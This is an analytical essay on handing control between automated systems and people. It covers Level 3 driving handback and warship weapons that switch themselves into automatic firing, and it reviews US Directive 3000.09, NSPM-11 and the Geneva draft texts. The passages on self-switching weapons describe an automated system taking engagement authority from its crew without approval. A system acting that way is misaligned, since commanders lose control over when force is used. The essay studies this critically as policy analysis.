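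Mercedes has dropped Drive Pilot from the S-Class it launched in January 2026, in favour of a Level 2 system. Reports of its later plans conflict. WardsAuto reported that the company was developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles an hour, and in June a Mercedes executive told Dickmann (2026) that "we are not giving up on Level 3". But in November technology chief Jörg Burzer said that Mercedes would skip Level 3 and expected Level 4 cars after 2030, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a story the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reposted from another outlet. Burzer's statement is probably the better guide because it is more recent, unless the repost left out a qualification.

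Padeanu (2026) reported in November, in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, that BMW does not offer Level 3 in its facelifted 7 Series because too few customers wanted it, though development continues. Stellantis shelved its own system in 2025 because it was expensive and hard to validate, and buyers showed limited interest (S&P Global, 2026).

China, by contrast, approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, introduced mandatory safety standards for Level 3 and Level 4 in August 2026, and is working on a second batch of approvals, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Volkswagen has begun tests in Hefei and aims to have the technology ready by 2027. Changan expects mass production that year, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026).

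*Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reported that a fleet of one approved model, the Arcfox Alpha S, had covered more than 150,000 kilometres by mid-October. A motorist who drives 15,000 kilometres a year covers that distance in ten years, and it is far too little to show how often handing control back to the driver goes wrong.

The European withdrawals also provide little evidence about handback, because the companies mainly blame cost, demand and the narrow conditions in which the systems worked. BMW did cite safety when it postponed Level 3 in 2021, but without more detail it is unclear whether handback was the concern. Still, Mercedes's Level 2 system requires the driver to watch the road throughout, and its planned Level 4 cars would not need a driver, so neither would hand a moving car back to someone who had not been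 watching the road.

### Handing back a weapon during a raid

A ship's crew would probably be watching its displays during an attack, unlike a driver reading a newspaper. But watching the system fire is different from having decided each shot. An officer who suddenly regains engagement authority needs to know which tracks the ship has already fired at, which interceptors are still in flight, which missiles have got through, and whether any friendly aircraft have arrived since the raid began. The officer could press the first button in two seconds, but without that information may fire twice at one missile and leave another alone, or shoot at a returning fighter.

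Suppose it takes 10 seconds to form that picture, 15 seconds to decide on each missile and 20 seconds for an interceptor to reach it. The officer could stop the first missile only if at least 45 seconds remained when control came back, and would need 60 for the second, 75 for the third and 90 for the fourth. If four missiles were 60 seconds away at that point, the ship could stop two of them.

This can be worse if the machine hands back control because its friend-or-foe equipment or radar has failed, since the officer must then decide using a poorer display. A takeover request in those conditions may be more effective at shifting blame to the officer than at giving the officer control.

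If the driver doesn't respond, a car can stop. Other traffic may hit a car standing in a motorway lane, but stopping is usually better than continuing to drive blind. A weapon whose operator doesn't respond while missiles are approaching has no similarly safe fallback, because the missiles may kill the crew if it stops firing, and it may kill the passengers of an airliner if it continues.

The choice depends on what is nearby, so the captain would have to make it before the raid. The weapon might cease fire near a busy air route and leave only its decoys on automatic. In empty waters, it might keep firing at close, fast tracks heading for the ship. This would be automatic mode with fewer permitted targets than before.

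The weapon system could also return tracks one at a time, giving the officer those with enough time left for a decision and keeping the ones about to hit, much as a car keeps its emergency braking. For a short period, though, the officer and the system would be responsible for different missiles on the same display. If the officer mistook a returned track for one the system still controlled, neither might respond to that missile. Where time allows, Gold's gradual return suggests a simpler approach in which the system continues to identify tracks and choose weapons but begins to require the officer's approval before it fires.

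### What should end an automatic mode

The simplest way to end automatic mode is a timer. It prevents a crew from leaving the weapon on automatic for hours after the danger has passed, and everyone can know in advance when automatic mode will end. A visible countdown would also let the officer prepare, and the driving studies suggest that people respond faster when they expect a request to take over.

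A timer does not track the attack. If it runs for two minutes and a second wave appears after 110 seconds, the weapon returns to manual ten seconds later, while most of those missiles are still on their way. The crew could be allowed to extend the time, but someone would have to remember to do it, and it would add a task in the middle of a raid. If the weapon extended the time itself, that would be another system-invoked shift.

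A person can order a weapon out of automatic mode because of something the machine cannot detect, such as a radio call that friendly jets are returning. The command must therefore be available at any moment, and it should take effect immediately. If it is the only way out of automatic mode, however, it has the same weakness as a manual way in, because somebody has to think of using it. Patriot batteries apparently stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles after the loss of the Tornado, with standby launchers as the safeguard. A person can also give the command by accident. In Gold's simulator, the automation switched off as soon as the driver steered or braked. This suits a car, but it would be dangerous for a weapon if an officer leaned on the wrong control.

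Ending the mode when the threat ends seems to fit its purpose best, but it is hard to know when the threat has ended. An empty radar display may mean that the raid is over or that the next missile is still below the horizon, so the weapon would have to wait through a quiet interval before leaving automatic. If that interval were 60 seconds, an enemy could keep a ship in automatic for an hour by sending one cheap drone every 50 seconds, or 72 in all. Waiting also endangers friendly aircraft, because those launched to meet the attack tend to return soon after it. Gettysburg fired on its own carrier's jets as they returned from a mission.

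These methods work better together. A command should always end the mode. When the threat ends, the weapon should start handing control back and show what it has fired at and what remains in the air. From then on, a person should have to approve any new target. The timer should set an outer limit, with several minutes' notice where possible, as the air traffic controllers who reviewed CODA wanted.

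The timer may run out while missiles are still inbound and nobody is answering. Stopping the weapon then would respect the captain's limit but might lose the ship, while letting it continue would exceed that limit. A captain could settle this beforehand by allowing the weapon to finish engaging tracks it had already identified as missiles, but not to engage new ones. The ship would still be undefended against a second wave until someone gave an order.

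## US policy and the Geneva weapons talks on changes of autonomy

UN Regulation No. 157 specifies, almost second by second, how a car may hand control back to its driver. No public rule covers changes of control over a weapon in such detail. The closest texts are Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and the drafts that governments have been discussing in Geneva. Both deal mainly with whether people keep enough judgment over the use of force. Readers have to infer who may switch a weapon to automatic, using clauses written for other purposes.

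### What the Pentagon requires of controls and displays

The latest public version of the Department of Defense directive is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets an operator has selected, and autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

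The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the rule does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand, but people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A captain who activates a doctrine statement decides all four, at least in outline. If the weapon can switch itself to automatic, the captain can still decide how, where and why to use it, but the weapon partly determines when.

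Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for deleting several references to "control" from the 2012 version. A Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. A change of mode illustrates the difference. A captain who approves a trigger in port has exercised judgment about it, but may have no control over the weapon when it switches.

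The requirements for displays and controls are more relevant to changes of autonomy. The display must make clear which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform, and must give "transparent feedback on system status". The 2012 version required only that the display be understandable and the feedback "traceable", so the newer wording better supports operators' awareness of the system's current mode. A display that met the newer requirements might have helped the Patriot director who ordered launchers to ready in 2003 without realising that the batteries were in automatic mode.

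The directive does not specify how conspicuous the feedback must be, or whether it must come before the change or can come after. A short label like the one Boeing 747 pilots often missed might comply.

Designers must also provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". This requirement guarantees operators a way to turn automatic mode on and off, but it does not limit that power to operators. A weapon with a clearly marked switch would satisfy it even if the weapon's software could also turn on automatic mode.

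Under another clause, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing. This is the closest the 2023 text comes to requiring a system-invoked change, and it moves authority toward the operator. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area. But the limits apply to each engagement, which lasts seconds for a gun like Phalanx, so a weapon could finish every engagement on time and still stay in automatic for weeks.

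### The 2012 clause on lost communications

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) forbade one kind of system-invoked shift, in which a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses contact with its operator and starts choosing its own targets. Designers had to ensure that a weapon that lost contact "does not autonomously select and engage" any target that an authorised person had not already selected. In Scharre's terms, the weapon had to be "fail-safe".

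The clause did not apply to a ship with a crew aboard, or to a shift set off by a heavy attack or an overloaded operator. A weapon that broke the rule could still go ahead if two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it before development and again before fielding.

The 2023 version has no such clause. Neither Human Rights Watch's comparison of the two versions nor Scharre's notes on the paragraph that used to contain it mention the removal. The clause's effect remains in part, because a semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which its designers intend it to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone built to choose its own targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it would normally need two rounds of approval from three senior officials. Under the old version, designers were not to build such a drone without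 special approval, whereas the new version requires review but has no presumption against it.

The 2023 directive exempts a weapon from senior review if it defends a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel, fires only at objects, and has an operator supervising it. Scharre points out that the old directive required senior approval for such weapons, and that the new exemption isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks.

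Suppose a gun on an uncrewed boat needs approval for each shot while the link works, and switches to automatic fire when the link fails. The 2012 directive barred this by default, but the 2023 directive deleted that clause. Senior review now depends on whether anyone is still supervising the gun. The glossary describes a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. A contractor might argue that the gun qualifies because it was designed to let operators intervene whenever the link is up. The more natural reading is that a mode which starts only when the operator is cut off is unsupervised, so the gun needs review.

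### Whether a threat may trigger automatic mode

The 2023 directive does not forbid a weapon from switching itself to automatic when it detects an attack. Much of the uncertainty arises because the glossary's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the word "activated", which the glossary does not define.

Suppose an officer turns on a ship's gun at 8:00 in a mode that needs approval for each shot, and at 8:40 a trigger condition switches it to automatic mode. On one reading of the definition, the officer activated the whole weapon at 8:00, and the later switch was part of how it works. On the second, the officer activated only the approval mode, so nobody activated the automatic one. The first reading fits the wording better, though the definition is meant to classify weapons rather than settle who may start them. But that reading implies that a person can activate an autonomous weapon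 while intending to approve every shot.

A doctrine statement is easier to classify under the directive. The directive treats a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a group that an operator can select, but not "a general class of targets". A doctrine statement for low, fast tracks describes a class, so a ship firing under it counts as an autonomous weapon even though the captain approved the statement. However, the captain has clearly activated the weapon, and the crew can stop it.

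A self-switching weapon might meet resistance in the approval process. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes need senior review, and any self-switching weapon has both. But the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, crewed vehicles or occupied bases against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they fire at objects and not at people. These are the attacks for which a military would want self-switching. The most likely self-switching weapon, a warship's gun or missile defence, would therefore skip senior review and go through the ordinary rules for buying weapons, with a written record of why it was exempt.

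Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty against weapons that people do not meaningfully control, concedes that this exemption may be legitimate. The exemption is easy to defend for a gun whose crew turns on automatic mode. A system that can turn on that mode without the crew raises new questions about false alarms and deception, but the exemption does not distinguish between these two kinds of weapon.

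The exemption for supervised weapons also favors a trigger that is harder to justify. A switch that operates only when the crew has stopped responding may be the most defensible kind, but the weapon is then hard to call supervised because nobody can stop it. A workload trigger is harder to justify, since it may take authority from officers who are still thinking. It fits the exemption better because those officers are at their consoles and could in principle press a button to stop the weapon.

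Commanders cannot use the exemption to change a weapon's nature in the field. They must use each weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. If the Pentagon had approved a weapon only as semi-autonomous, a unit that installed software to switch it to automatic would need a new basis for using it.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive a required senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The Congressional Research Service reports that a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. It remains hard to judge how demanding the review is. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it.

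### What testers would have to check

The directive describes mode changes most exactly in its section on testing. It calls a weapon's status its "operating state" and a table of how the weapon can move between states a "state transition matrix". A simple version for a gun with three states might look like this, with an invented trigger added.

| Present state | What can move it to standby | What can move it to semi-automatic | What can move it to automatic |
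|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | Operator | – | Operator |
| Semi-automatic | Operator | – | Operator, **or eight fast tracks** |
| Automatic | Operator | Operator | – |

The table leaves one ordinary route blank because this gun always goes from standby straight to automatic or stays where it is until the operator restarts it. Adding the trigger changes a single cell, giving the gun a new way into a state it already had.

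Under the testing rules, any change made after a weapon has passed its first operational tests must go through suitable checks to make sure that safety features still work. If the change creates a new or revised operating state, the weapon must undergo additional testing in that state, as the Pentagon's director of operational testing directs. If the change affects only the transitions between states, it "may require" new operational tests of the whole system. Self-switching changes only the transitions, so it falls under the weaker rule. One could argue that it does not change the matrix at all, since the gun could already move from semi-automatic to automatic and the glossary does not mention what causes a move.

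A careful tester would reject that argument, because the directive elsewhere requires weapons to work as expected against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. For a self-switching gun, those countermeasures should include attempts to set off the trigger for the switch and attacks that stay just below its threshold.

The directive also does not specify what the tests should count. It is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A false switch to automatic is not an unintended engagement if nothing meets the conditions for firing, so a trigger could go off wrongly many times on an empty test range without the tests recording a false shot. The under secretary for research is responsible for setting minimum levels of reliability and could set one for false switches as well as false shots, but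 the directive gives no figure for either.

### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to issue it and required a review every year after that. According to Human Rights Watch, earlier versions could stand for up to ten years.

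The deadline was 3 September, but by early December no updated text was public and no news outlet had reported that the Pentagon had issued one. It is therefore unknown what the update would change about displays, lost communications or the exemption for massed attacks. Congress might learn of a change before the public does, because the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of altering the directive and explain why, according to the Congressional Research Service. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, so some of the new policy may never be public.

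The memorandum's wording could support either a stricter or a looser rule on mode changes. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a clause requiring a person to start automatic mode could look like such a barrier. But it also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which it defines as a succession of individuals who exercise authority. A weapon is not such an individual, so if it takes over decisions to fire, someone in the chain must have given it that power. A factory-set trigger that the captain never approved would be hard to reconcile with that definition.

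In a letter about the update, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He warned that foreign adversaries might cause such incidents by manipulating weapons the military had fielded hastily. If a weapon could switch modes by itself, adversaries could try to trigger the switch as well as the shot.

Gallego had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A defence official told the outlet that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, because the directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further human intervention after activation, and the Congressional Research Service states that American policy does not prohibit them.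 Officials who believe the directive already keeps a person in the loop may see little reason to add a clause about who changes the mode.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable, since commanders don't want weapons that shoot down their own aircraft. But even a perfectly reliable trigger would move authority from the crew, and reliability does not settle whether the crew should have to agree. Horowitz also thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law. A Senate defence bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but like the directive, it does not define that phrase.

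Others want to update the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for revising the existing categories, not replacing them. CSIS would go further and treat the software that selects targets and coordinates weapons as a weapon system. This would matter if such software ordered an air-defence battery to switch to automatic. The directive defines an "operator" as a person, so the order would not be an operator's command. But the directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons, and the Pentagon might put the coordinating software in that category. The directive would then cover the battery but not the software that changed its mode. CSIS's proposal would bring that software under the directive.

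### What the Geneva drafts cover

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

The group's working draft is called the rolling text because the chair revises it as the talks proceed. The 2024 and 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", a term the United States has repeatedly resisted. They also included limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, as well as measures to let people supervise and deactivate it.

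A doctrine statement can meet those limits fairly easily. The captain names a kind of target and a distance from the ship, and can switch the rule off at the end of a watch. A weapon that switches itself to automatic mode could have the same limits, but a limit on duration controls only how long that mode lasts. If the mode could begin at any time during a six-month deployment, a pilot flying nearby would learn very little from knowing that it lasts at most two minutes.

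The drafts share a weakness with the Pentagon's directive: they contain far more about stopping a weapon than about starting it. People can use a power to deactivate a weapon only if they know it is active. A crew that turned on its ship's automatic mode can usually be assumed to know, but if the ship switched to that mode by itself, the crew has to notice the change first.

#### France and Germany

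French and German proposals contain the language closest to a rule on mode changes. They would outlaw fully autonomous weapons that operate outside human control and the chain of command. France has described such weapons as able to set their own objectives, or to change their initial programme or mission framework without human validation. The programme includes the rules for using the weapon and engaging targets.

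Whether this covers a gun that switches modes by itself depends on what counts as altering the programme. If engineers built in the condition for switching, the gun is following its programme when it switches. But the crew chose a rule under which a person approves each shot, and from their point of view the gun has replaced it with one that requires no approval.

It also depends on when a person must validate the change. If the captain studied the trigger before sailing, set its threshold and left it on, that looks like human validation in advance. If the manufacturer set the trigger and the captain could not disable it, the captain did not validate the change. A few more words settling this would make the French and German wording much stronger. Even then, a supervised gun on a crewed ship would probably fall outside the ban, because it remains under a commander who can shut it down.

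#### China

In 2018, China proposed banning weapons that have five features together. Such a weapon would be lethal, act without human control throughout a task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve. A weapon evolves, in China's definition, if it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

Few weapons a navy would buy meet all five conditions, and the least likely to be met is that the weapon be impossible to stop. A gun that switches to automatic whenever it detects eight fast tracks also fails the condition that the weapon evolve, because it responds to those tracks the same way throughout a deployment.

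A trigger that adjusts itself poses a different danger. The Dutch naval prototype set its threshold from an officer's response times. If a weapon kept recalculating such a threshold at sea, a delay that had no effect in the first month might, to the crew's surprise, shift the decision to fire to the weapon in the fourth. China's wording describes this danger better than the other texts do, but its remaining conditions would leave such a weapon legal. Under US policy, software changes of this kind should at least require the weapon to be tested again.

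#### The Red Cross, Russia and the United States

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons used against people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and use only where civilians are absent. It also recommended that people be able to supervise these weapons effectively, with "timely intervention and deactivation".

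This is the most demanding of the texts for a weapon that changes its own engagement authority, because it emphasizes prediction. A captain can predict fairly well what a narrow trigger will do in empty waters, but a workload trigger is much harder to predict because it depends on how busy a few officers are on a given night. The requirement for timely intervention would also rule out a veto period too short for a crew to use.

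Russia has resisted binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough and that each country should be free to decide how its people control their weapons. Under that approach, a navy could adopt either a doctrine statement or a gun that switches modes by itself without seeking outside approval, if it judged that the weapon could comply with the laws of war.

The United States has also opposed a new treaty and argued for voluntary commitments instead. Human Rights Watch reports that a 2021 US proposal for a code of conduct won little support. According to Scharre, the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been central to the American position at the United Nations. The United States has therefore brought to Geneva the same flexible standard it uses at home, which does not rule out self-switching.

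### A doctrine statement and a self-switching gun compared

The table applies each text to two defences on a crewed warship. In one, the captain activates a rule that lets the ship fire automatically at low, fast missiles. In the other, the ship needs approval for each shot until it detects a raid, then switches itself to automatic. The crew can stop the firing in both cases.

| Text | Captain's doctrine statement | Ship that switches itself |
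|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 | Allowed without senior review | Not forbidden; the clause on lost links covers only uncrewed vehicles |
| US directive, 2023 | Allowed without senior review | Not forbidden, and probably exempt from senior review |
| Geneva drafts, 2024 and 2025 | Acceptable with limits on target, area and time | Acceptable with the same limits; who starts automatic mode is left open |
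| France and Germany | Acceptable, since a person validated the rule | Probably acceptable if a commander approved the trigger |
| China, 2018 | Outside the proposed ban | Outside the proposed ban, even with a trigger that learns |
| Red Cross, 2021 | Acceptable away from civilians | Doubtful unless the captain can predict when it will switch and what it will hit |

None of the texts endorses a ship that switches itself to automatic mode, but none clearly forbids it either. Their drafters may not have had such a ship in mind, since people turn on automatic mode in the published descriptions of fielded weapons. A company that offered a navy such a weapon could still truthfully say that the weapon broke no rule, and the navy would need its own reasons to refuse it.

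The texts also rarely distinguish between triggers. Most would treat a ship that switches modes when it detects four incoming missiles almost the same as one that switches when its officers answer alerts slowly. The Red Cross's test of prediction distinguishes them most clearly. Under the American directive, the difference would have to emerge during testing, or in a senior review that neither ship is likely to need.

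### Legal force and the missing clause

Governments disagree about whether any rules from the Geneva talks should be legally binding. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2023 that more than 70 countries considered a new treaty necessary, urgent and achievable. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the expert group has also considered political declarations, which would have no legal force.

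The undecided legal status matters less for a rule on changes of mode than for a ban on whole classes of weapon, because a navy can adopt such a rule for its own weapons without a treaty requiring it, and its crews benefit even if the enemy does not do the same. The experts could also easily add the missing clause to their draft. It might require that a person start any mode in which a weapon selects and fires at targets by itself, and that this person know what the weapon may then shoot at.

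Such a clause should not trouble the navies that use Aegis or Phalanx, whose crews already turn on automatic mode themselves. It would be harder to decide whether a captain who approves a trigger in advance has started the mode. If so, a captain could approve a broad workload trigger on the first day of a deployment, and the clause would restrain almost nothing. If not, a ship whose crew had been killed or knocked unconscious could not defend itself unless somebody had already put it in automatic. The drafters could allow advance approval only for a named kind of target, within a set area and for a set number of hours, which is close to what a good doctrine statement already contains.
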